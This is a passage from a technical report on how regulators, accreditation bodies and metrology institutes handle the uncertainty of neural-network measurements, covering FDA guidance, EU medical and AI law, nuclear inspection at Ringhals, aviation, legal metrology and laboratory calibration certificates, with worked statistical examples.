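Suppose both widths have independent errors with a standard uncertainty of 0.2 mm. If an artery narrows from 5.0 to 1.5 mm, the narrowing is 70%, with a standard uncertainty of 4 percentage points. The standard uncertainty rises to 8 points for an artery that narrows by the same percentage from 2.5 to 0.75 mm. A specification that gave one uncertainty for all readings of 70% would be wrong for at least one of these arteries.

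The user instructions should include the same uncertainty information, and FDA prefers that it appear on the screen whenever possible. The instructions should also tell users which image checks to make and what to do when a check fails. FDA accepts that manufacturers cannot always express a function's uncertainty as a specific metric. In that case, the submission should list the main sources of variability, such as pixel size and image noise, but a doctor cannot calculate a guard band from such a list.

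### The fully automated example

The FDA illustrates its recommendations with three versions of a tool that measures arterial narrowing. In the manual version, the user places every point and can see how the measurement was made. In the semi-automated version, the user inspects the software's outline and would probably notice a gross error, but might miss a small bias. The fully automated version may skip this inspection.

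FDA therefore expects the most evidence for the third version, the automated tool. The manufacturer should test it on clinical data covering the full variety of expected cases, including difficult ones. Phantoms may help but probably cannot replace clinical data. For the semi-automated tool, a manufacturer may rely on phantoms alone if it can explain why the results should carry over to clinical images. The instructions for the automated tool should describe its common failure modes, and FDA also wants users to know when an output might be wrong but look plausible. For example, a network might report a 35 mm mass as 29 mm.

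If a manufacturer claims that its automated device is more accurate than manual measurement, FDA expects a comparison with expert users. That comparison alone cannot prove the claim, because when the two disagree, the experts may be wrong. In its semi-automated example, FDA warns that better reproducibility may not mean better accuracy.

### What a full budget would add

The table compares the guidance with the template budget for a nodule's diameter.

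| Line of the budget | What FDA recommends | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the measurand | A description, with units | An uncertainty for an incomplete definition |
| Image noise and pixel size | Consideration as sources of error | A separate value for each |
| Model error | Tests of bias, precision and linearity | A distinction between the error of one output and that of an average |
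| Calibration line | No specific recommendation | The uncertainty of any correction |
| Reference values | An appropriate reference standard | The uncertainty of that standard, and its link to the metre |
| Difference between phantom and patient | Clinical data for fully automated devices | A test of commutability |
| Changes since calibration | Image checks by the user, where performance depends on them | An allowance for drift |
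| Combined uncertainty | The most suitable metric for the device | A rule for combining contributions, and a coverage probability |

The guidance mentions "traceable materials" as an example of a phantom, but does not recommend establishing a traceability chain. A manufacturer could follow every recommendation and still produce untraceable volume measurements. The guidance also permits a manufacturer to supply a complete GUM uncertainty budget.

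Recommendations in FDA's guidance documents, which use the word "should", are not binding, and a manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies the law. The underlying labelling rules are binding, but they do not prescribe an uncertainty calculation.

### The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

In January 2025, FDA published a broader draft guidance for all medical devices that use AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It is still a draft, marked "Not for implementation". FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, which is for documents that FDA finishes if resources permit. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, FDA has since made it a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027.

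In the draft, the FDA says that information on the uncertainty of outputs helps its reviewers interpret them. It recommends repeatability and reproducibility studies where feasible, and says that devices may need these studies if they estimate a quantity that has an accepted reference method. It also recognises that such studies are not possible for some devices, for instance because repeated scans would expose patients to too much radiation.

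These studies summarise scatter as a standard deviation or a coefficient of variation. The FDA notes that the studies do not measure the reference standard, and suggests that reducing scatter may be an inexpensive way to improve a product. This advice needs some care for a learned estimator, because shrinking its estimates towards the average also reduces scatter.

For continuous outputs, the draft lists methods that would reveal such a fault. One is Deming regression, which fits a line while allowing for errors in both the device and the reference. Another is Bland–Altman analysis, which gives the mean difference between two measurement methods and the range that contains about 95% of the individual differences.

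The draft also recommends a confidence interval for every performance estimate in the labelling. This interval describes the uncertainty of the estimate, but is easily mistaken for the uncertainty of an individual result. Suppose a network's diameters for 100 independent nodules differ from the reference by 0.3 mm on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 mm. The 95% confidence interval for the mean difference is 0.3 ± 0.16 mm, and with 10,000 nodules it would shrink to 0.3 ± 0.016 mm. The 95% range for individual differences, which is the relevant one for a patient's nodule, would still be −1.3 to 1.9 mm.

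The FDA asks manufacturers to account for repeated measurements from the same patient. If 50 patients have four nodules each, and the errors within a patient have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 nodules give the same precision as 80 independent ones when estimating the mean error. Treating all 200 as independent would make the confidence interval more than a third too narrow.

Rejecting images can also make a device look more accurate than it is. The draft compares two devices with the same diagnostic model, one of which may appear more accurate because it rejects more images as low quality and so discards difficult cases. Suppose a nodule network rejects 100 of 1,000 scans and measures 95% of the rest to within 2 mm. If it would have failed on every rejected scan, the figure for all 1,000 is 85.5%. FDA recommends calculating this worst case and reporting the share of rejected cases. Buyers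 also need that share to know how often to expect no result.

The draft uses "calibration" in both senses. It calls for a description of any calibration that users must regularly perform, including how they can tell when to recalibrate the device. This could cover metrological calibration by a hospital. Elsewhere, the draft lists calibration plots for risk scores, which concern probability calibration.

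### Reading the summary of a cleared device

Guidance documents show only what FDA recommends, so finding out what it has accepted means looking at individual devices. According to the draft, FDA's website has public summaries for most marketing authorisations. Many imaging devices reach the market through the 510(k) route. In this route FDA decides whether a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, so clearance does not certify an uncertainty budget.

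Under the draft, these summaries would describe the validation data and, where applicable, the statistical confidence and uncertainty of the predictions. A reader interested in measurement needs four facts about each device: the reference standard, the number of independent cases, the metric, and whether the user sees an uncertainty beside each result. The metric often has to be restated in measurement terms. The figures in the next table are illustrative and do not describe any cleared device.

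| Reported figure | What it implies for one result | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error of 0.9 mm | About ±2.3 mm (k = 2), if errors are normal and unbiased | Small and large lesions may differ |
| Correlation of 0.95 with the reference | About ±2.5 mm (k = 2) if true sizes have a standard deviation of 4 mm, and twice that if it is 8 mm | Bias and shrinkage do not lower the correlation |
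| Average overlap of 0.90 with manual outlines | For a lesion with this overlap, a volume difference of anything from zero to 22% | The manual outlines may share an error |
| Coefficient of variation of 5% | Repeat measurements usually within 14% of each other | All of them may be biased |

A high overlap between the network's outline and the manual one is weak evidence that their volumes agree. If the network's outline lies entirely inside the manual one, an overlap of 0.90 means the manual volume is 22% larger. The overlap can also be 0.90 when the volumes are equal but one outline is slightly displaced.

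Anyone who surveys the summaries should first fix a selection rule, such as the most recent clearances in which a network outputs a size or volume. Without one, they could easily pick devices that support a favoured conclusion. A few devices are also weak evidence about the whole market. If five devices chosen at random all lacked an uncertainty for each result, up to 45% of all such devices could still provide one, at 95% confidence. With 30 devices, the limit falls to about 10%. However, a single example would show that FDA has cleared a device without a per-result uncertainty.

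### European rules

Three EU laws can apply to medical measurements made by neural networks. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software that measures tumours on scans. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) covers tests on samples such as blood, including software that interprets them. The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI under either regulation. The MDR became applicable in 2021 and the IVDR in 2022, although A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* notes that the EU has extended their transition periods several times.

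| Law | Requirement for measurements | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| MDR, Annex I | Sufficient accuracy, precision and stability, with limits of accuracy stated by the manufacturer | Since 2021, with transition periods |
| IVDR, Annex I | Metrological traceability of the values assigned to calibrators and control materials | Since 2022, with transition periods |
| AI Act, Article 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy, declared in the instructions with the metrics used | From 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices |

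The MDR also requires measurements to be in legal units, such as millimetres for a diameter. Its phrase "limits of accuracy" is less precise than an expanded uncertainty because it does not specify a coverage probability. Suppose a manufacturer states limits of ±1 mm. The standard uncertainty is 0.51 mm if this is a 95% interval with normal errors, 0.58 mm if it is the largest possible error and every value in the range is equally likely, and 1 mm if it is one standard deviation. A hospital needs to ask which meaning applies before it uses the figure in a decision rule.

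The IVDR comes closest to metrological practice. When a test depends on calibrators, the manufacturer must ensure that their assigned values are traceable through suitable reference materials or reference measurement procedures of a higher order. The MDR has no equivalent rule for scans. This is probably partly because a laboratory can prepare a blood-like material with a known glucose concentration, but there is no way to provide hospitals with living tumours of certified volume.

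Traceable calibrators still do not guarantee a traceable patient result, because a calibrator may not be commutable with fresh blood.

Article 15 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with organisations such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. Manufacturers must declare accuracy levels and metrics, but the article does not require them to provide an uncertainty for each result or a traceability chain. A manufacturer could satisfy the wording by declaring a mean absolute error of 0.9 mm, and a doctor would still not know the uncertainty of an individual diameter measurement.

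The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to postpone its high-risk rules for products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, and Cooley gives 27 July as the day it entered into force. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) had set out changes to the MDR and IVDR, along with a change to the list of product laws in the AI Act's Annex I that would have made most of the act inapplicable to medical devices. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, the Council and Parliament agreed on 7 May 2026 to keep medical devices within the act's full scope.

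Manufacturers also lack most of the technical standards. Under the act, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard counts as complying with the corresponding requirement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. As of October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). This gives metrologists an opportunity, because a standard on accuracy could define how to state uncertainty, which the law does not.

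Older devices may be exempt from these requirements. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market, which under the act's original wording lasts until their design changes significantly. A manufacturer that sells a frozen network before August 2028 might therefore never have to meet Article 15 for it unless it substantially redesigns the network.

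### Should every result carry an uncertainty?

FDA prefers uncertainty to be shown on screen, but regulators could go further and require an uncertainty for each individual result. The main argument for this is that identical readings can justify different decisions. Suppose doctors treat an artery that has narrowed by 70% or more, and the software reads 66% for two patients. The chance that the true narrowing is at least 70% is about 17% in the 5 mm artery from the earlier example and about 32% in the 2.5 mm artery. A single average uncertainty of 6 percentage points would give 25% for both, which is too high for the first patient and too low for the second. The doctor might reasonably order another test for only one of them.

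The argument for reporting uncertainty is stronger for fully automated devices. A radiologist who measures a diameter with a manual tool sees when the edge is blurred and knows that the measurement is doubtful. Anyone who reads only a network's number in the patient's record doesn't get that warning, and reporting an uncertainty with the number would partly restore it.

The most obvious objection to displaying an interval is the cost of validating it. In the draft, FDA expects manufacturers to validate every output in a way that suits its type, and a displayed interval is an additional output. A manufacturer needs about 200 independent cases to check the coverage of 95% intervals to within 3 percentage points. Checking three size classes on each of two makes of scanner takes about 1,200 cases, each with a reference value. The manufacturer has to repeat much of this work after retraining,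 even if a predetermined change control plan removes the need for a new application.

An interval is also an added product claim. FDA wants studies with pre-defined acceptance criteria behind any performance claim, so a manufacturer that displays no interval has less to prove. This gives manufacturers a reason to resist a requirement to display intervals. The argument for imposing one is that, without it, a company that shows ±2 mm may look worse to buyers than a competitor that shows an equally uncertain diameter with no interval.

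Clinicians might also misread the uncertainty. In the first nodule example, growth of 1.0 ± 1.1 mm included zero, which a doctor could take to mean "no growth". If every value of growth was equally plausible beforehand, the same numbers give a 96% chance that the nodule has grown. A narrow interval can also make doctors overconfident if it leaves out a shared bias in the labels. FDA's draft warns that poorly designed visualisations meant to explain a model's output can significantly mislead users, and recommends testing them with the people who will use them. It makes sense to test the display of intervals in the same way. The risk of misreading does not justify hiding the uncertainty, because doctors may treat a number shown without it as exact.

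The most serious objection to requiring an uncertainty for each result is that the methods for estimating it can fail in the cases where doctors most need it. In one example, conformal intervals covered 95% of all nodules but only 43% of the small ones. If a regulator required per-result uncertainties without testing their coverage in such groups, hospitals could end up displaying results that look more precise than they are.

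A manufacturer can avoid much of this difficulty by measuring the uncertainty separately for each combination of lesion size and scanner type, and having the software display the value that applies to the current scan. Thirty independent cases per combination determine the scatter to about 13%, so six combinations need 180 cases. FDA already recommends covering the whole operating range, so this is a modest extension that regulators could reasonably require of any fully automated device whose output informs treatment. A network that estimates its own uncertainty for each scan should replace these fixed values only if its intervals prove more reliable on independent cases, including small lesions and poor images.

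## What industrial regulators, accreditation bodies and metrology institutes accept

Outside medicine, at least one regulated industry has approved a neural network for a safety inspection, but that network finds flaws without measuring them. There are four main routes to acceptance.

| Route | Main evidence | Known approval of a network |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspection | A written technical case, and blind trials on flawed test pieces | Yes, for detection, in Sweden in 2025 |
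| Aviation | Control of data and training, and tests across a declared range of use | None publicly known |
| Legal metrology | Tests against maximum permissible errors, and protected software | None publicly known |
| Laboratory accreditation | A validated method, an evaluated uncertainty and traceable references | No certificate for a network publicly known |

### Nuclear inspection

Plant operators use non-destructive testing, such as ultrasound, to look for cracks without damaging the part. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) advises them on how to show that an inspection works. ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) combines a technical justification with practical trials. The justification is a written case based on physics, modelling, laboratory studies and past experience. The trials use test pieces with deliberate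 flaws. An independent panel assesses all the evidence. The methodology is not a code or standard, so what a plant must do depends on national rules. In Sweden, plant operators follow a joint specification to meet the national regulations, according to *Qualify NDE System* (2022) from the Swedish Qualification Centre (SQC), which assesses the inspections.

The written case matters because flawed test pieces are too expensive to make in large numbers. If an inspection finds all ten flaws in a trial, that result alone gives 95% confidence that the probability of detection is above 74%. Inspectors usually supplement the trial result with physical reasoning. They test the flaws that reflect sound worst and argue that the inspection will also find easier ones.

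This argument is weaker for a network, which may miss an easy flaw because its training data contained nothing similar. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) therefore expects developers to rely more on experiments and less on physical reasoning. Flaw types that were rare in the training data may count as worst cases, even if a human inspector would detect them easily.

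ENIQ wants the developer to freeze the network before qualification and to describe the training, test and qualification data, including how independent they are. It recommends one blind trial in place of the usual open and blind trials. A plant could train a second copy of the network on data from new inspections, but could not use that copy's results until it had also been qualified.

The developer must also estimate how much the results depend on the training data, for example by training several versions of the network. In service, ENIQ suggests watching the rate of false calls. Sound metal is far more common than flawed metal, so a network that receives unfamiliar data will probably produce extra false calls before anyone notices a missed crack.

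For sizing, the panel may set limits on the root-mean-square (RMS) error, which combines bias and scatter, and on the largest under- or oversizing. Suppose the RMS limit is 1.0 mm. A network that reads cracks 0.9 mm too shallow on average, with a scatter of 0.4 mm, has an RMS error of 0.98 mm and passes unless its largest undersizing exceeds the separate limit. Using the same trial data to correct the bias could reduce the RMS error to little more than 0.4 mm.

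A small trial is also a weak test of sizing accuracy. An unbiased network with a true RMS error of 1.2 mm has a 27% chance of showing an RMS error below 1.0 mm in a trial with ten flaws. These limits are acceptance criteria, whereas a GUM uncertainty budget would also include the uncertainty of the flaw sizes in the test pieces.

### The approval at Ringhals

The first approved use came in June 2025 at Ringhals, a Swedish nuclear plant owned by Vattenfall. The Finnish company Trueflaw developed the system with EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry. The system's neural network screens ultrasound data from the openings where long metal tubes pass through the reactor's steel lid. According to Trueflaw's *Nuclear Industry First AI Powered Ultrasonic Inspection in Ringhals, Sweden* (2025), SQC issued the qualification and Wesdyne carried out the inspection.

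A lid has 60 to 80 of these openings. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) compares the data from one lid to a strip four miles (6.4 km) long, on which the signs of a flaw might cover a quarter of an inch (6 mm). By one estimate, manual review takes 90 minutes per opening, or 90 to 120 hours for the lid. In field trials, the network flagged about 3% of the data, or about 190 m of the strip.

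In the blind test, the network had to find every flaw before the analysts could see any data, and it did. Everyone who then took the test with its help passed. EPRI Journal does not give the number of flaws, so readers cannot calculate a confidence limit from the 100% score. The account also comes from one of the system's developers.

Trueflaw stresses that human experts make the final decisions, but analysts who look only at the flagged areas cannot catch a crack the network missed elsewhere. ENIQ therefore wants the qualification of such a system to focus on finding and locating flaws. During the first outage at Ringhals, analysts checked all the data themselves. They came to trust the network within several days, and the plant relied on it from the start of the next outage.

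The approval shows that a frozen network can pass a demanding independent assessment, but it is not a precedent for measurement, because the network only marks areas for analysts to examine. EPRI is also working on flaw detection and length sizing for the core shroud and core barrel, steel structures inside the reactor vessel (Seuaciuc-Osorio, 2025, *AI/ML for Core Shroud and Core Barrel UT Analysis*). It was still developing the sizing in December 2025, and no regulator appears to have approved a network that sizes flaws in a nuclear plant.

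In the United States, a June 2025 presentation at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described machine-learning systems as nearly able to pass the performance tests for inspecting reactor lids. Research there was focused on assisting analysts.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft and their equipment in the EU. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a learned system works safely within a declared operational domain. This domain plays much the same role as the list of permitted inputs in a calibration record. Applicants must explain how they selected and labelled their data, test the system in normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and monitor it for drift in service.

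The amount of evidence required depends on the risk and on how far people rely on the output. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. For example, an engineer could use a network to suggest where a wing is worn and then measure each place with a calibrated gauge. If the engineer instead recorded the network's estimate of the wear, the network would need qualification in proportion to the risk.

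EASA also wants a clear link between the evidence and the aircraft's safety assessment. An ordinary expanded uncertainty may not provide one, because a safety assessment can depend on very rare errors. Suppose a network estimates the distance to another aircraft, and a dangerous error is acceptable in at most one estimate out of 100,000. For normally distributed errors, the safety margin would have to be 4.4 standard uncertainties instead of the usual 2. Real errors may not follow a normal distribution that far from the average. Demonstrating the rate directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 independent estimates with no dangerous errors.

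Most of EASA's detailed requirements are still proposals. In March 2024 it issued guidance on systems that assist or cooperate with people. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not yet responded to the public comments in September 2026, and that a second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA also released draft guidance on advanced automation in June 2026, which was open for comment until 12 August.

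France's national metrology and testing laboratory, LNE, was one of three partners in a two-year project to find practical ways of meeting EASA's requirements for learned systems, according to EASA's announcement of the final report. The project studied whether data are complete and representative, and how well models perform on new or altered inputs.

The most advanced application seems to be Daedalean's PilotEye, a camera system that detects other aircraft. EASA and the US regulator, the FAA, have been reviewing it together. In October 2025, the pilots' association AOPA reported that no regulator had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. No later approval appears to be public.

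### Instruments used in trade

Legal metrology covers measurements that the law regulates, such as those made by shop scales, petrol pumps and electricity meters. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) publishes model requirements that countries can adopt. WELMEC, a group of European legal metrology authorities, publishes guides to applying the EU's rules. A manufacturer normally submits a design for type approval, and an authorised body tests it against maximum permissible errors. Each instrument then needs its own check before use.

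The customer does not receive an uncertainty with each result. A European petrol pump, for example, is allowed an error of up to 0.5%, and buyer and seller both accept any reading from an approved pump. The error must therefore stay within that limit for practically every sale.

It is difficult to show that a network's error will stay within a permissible limit. Suppose a sawmill wants to buy timber using a network that estimates the volume of each log from camera images, with a permissible error of 3%. If all 50 logs in a test are within 3%, the mill can be 95% confident only that at least 94% of similar logs would also be within 3%. A flow meter needs fewer tests because its error changes smoothly with the flow rate, so tests at a few rates also indicate its error at the rates in between. The network's error could change abruptly when a log has loose bark or lies in shadow.

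The software rules are easier to meet. OIML's document D 31 and WELMEC's guide 7.2 require the manufacturer to identify the software that affects the measurement and protect it against changes. A network's weights are part of that software. The manufacturer can freeze them and publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, so that an inspector can detect any alteration. Retraining would change the checksum, and the manufacturer would have to return to the approval body with the new version. A network that kept learning in use could not easily meet these rules.

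Documenting the measuring algorithm is harder because the approval body can learn almost nothing about a network's accuracy from its weights. It would have to rely on tests, and the guides do not specify how many logs, or which kinds, would be enough.

No type approval appears to be public for an instrument that takes its legal reading from a neural network. The basic scheme does not rule one out, provided the network is frozen and the tests are broad enough.

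### Accredited laboratories

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories, applies now and does not exclude neural networks. An accreditation body assesses a laboratory for a particular scope, such as measuring the diameters of metal parts by CT, and the laboratory can issue accredited results only within that scope.

A laboratory can use a network within its own method or calibrate a customer's network. The first is probably easier. Suppose a laboratory already measures parts by CT and wants a network to replace the brightness threshold that locates the surface. It would have to validate the changed method, for instance by measuring calibrated workpieces, and re-evaluate the uncertainty. The certificate would describe the customer's part and would hardly need to mention the network.

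The standard also requires laboratories to validate software before they use it and again after changes. Commercial software in general use can count as sufficiently validated within the range it was designed for. A laboratory should not extend this allowance to a neural network, because the range in which a network works well depends on its training data, which the supplier may not disclose.

In Swedish nuclear inspection, the power companies' joint specification for qualification, *PBM2* (2021), already assigns tasks to an accredited laboratory and an accredited inspection body. These tasks do not amount to an accredited calibration of the network at Ringhals, which does not output sizes that could be calibrated.

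### A calibration certificate for a network

An accredited laboratory could probably issue a calibration certificate for a network today if the certificate covered a narrow use. The laboratory would have to calibrate the frozen network together with a particular instrument, and persuade its accreditation body to add this service to its scope of accreditation. The table shows what a certificate might contain for a network that measures nodules on CT, with illustrative values.

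| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Item calibrated | Network version 3.2, with the checksum of its weights, on one named scanner |
| Measurand | Longest diameter in any horizontal slice, with the edge at half brightness |
| Conditions | Phantom inserts from 4 to 22 mm, 1 mm slices, one dose and one reconstruction method |
| Reference values | 40 inserts, each with an expanded uncertainty of 0.02 mm |
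| Result at 12 mm | Correction of −0.3 mm, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.16 mm (k = 2) |
| Scatter of single outputs | Standard deviation of 0.5 mm |
| Traceability | To the metre, through the calibration of the machine that measured the inserts |

A hospital could easily misread the 0.16 mm, which is only the uncertainty of the correction. With the scatter included, a single new output has an expanded uncertainty of 1.0 mm. The certificate should therefore also report the scatter and explain how to combine the two. ISO/IEC 17025 does not allow a certificate to recommend a recalibration date unless the customer has agreed to it. The hospital would need its own rule for when the certificate stops applying, for example after any change of network version or reconstruction method.

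The laboratory can meet most of the requirements. It can identify the network by its checksum, measure the inserts accurately and calculate the uncertainty with established methods. It is also supposed to compare its results with those of other laboratories where possible. If no organised comparison exists for learned estimators, two laboratories could exchange a phantom and a copy of the network.

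The hardest requirement to meet is obtaining traceable reference values for the objects the customer measures. The certificate above is valid for phantom inserts, but the hospital wants to measure patients. If the network's bias on patients could differ from its bias on the inserts by up to 1.0 mm in either direction, the expanded uncertainty rises from 1.0 to 1.5 mm. The hospital would also need evidence for that 1.0 mm limit.

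A factory is in a better position because it can cut open some of its own parts. The first useful certificates are therefore more likely to cover pores in castings or cracks in welds than tumours.

### What metrology institutes are building

NPL has set up a Centre for AI Measurement as part of the UK government's AI Assurance Innovation Fund. In September 2026, the centre asked companies, researchers, regulators and standards bodies what they cannot yet test, in a call for evidence that closed on 9 October. The answers will help the centre decide which testing problems to tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). The call focuses on methods, measures, tools and testing infrastructure. It does not offer a calibration service or create any requirement for developers.

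China's market regulator and its National Development and Reform Commission jointly issued broader guidelines on AI metrology in 2026. According to *给人工智能装上“仪表盘”* (经济日报 [*Economic Daily*], 2026), the guidelines aim to make the performance of AI systems measurable, comparable and traceable. They support a national centre for measurement technology and the development of new measurement standards for AI. They also call for datasets of the highest metrological quality, standard reference datasets and test datasets. The centre, standards and datasets are still goals.

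European institutes have concentrated on uncertainty methods. The QUMPHY project studies learned models that interpret pulse signals from light sensors on the skin, and its work includes the blood pressure and heart rhythm tests described earlier. Mathmet, the European metrology network for mathematics and statistics, includes machine learning in its research agenda. Neither can approve a neural network. Accredited laboratories could adopt their methods through guides and standards, and an accreditation body could accept a well-documented method before those are published.

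Reference datasets would help most with the gap in the calibration certificate, if every value had a stated uncertainty and a documented link to a measurement standard. CT scans of metal parts, with flaw sizes measured after sectioning, could let laboratories test many networks without cutting up new parts each time. *Economic Daily* expects China's datasets to serve both training and evaluation, so developers and testers would need separate data.

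Stored scans can also calibrate only the network, not the factory's own scanner, because they come from someone else's machine. A factory that used them would still have to scan calibrated objects on its own machine, or show that its images are similar enough to the stored ones for the network to make the same errors.
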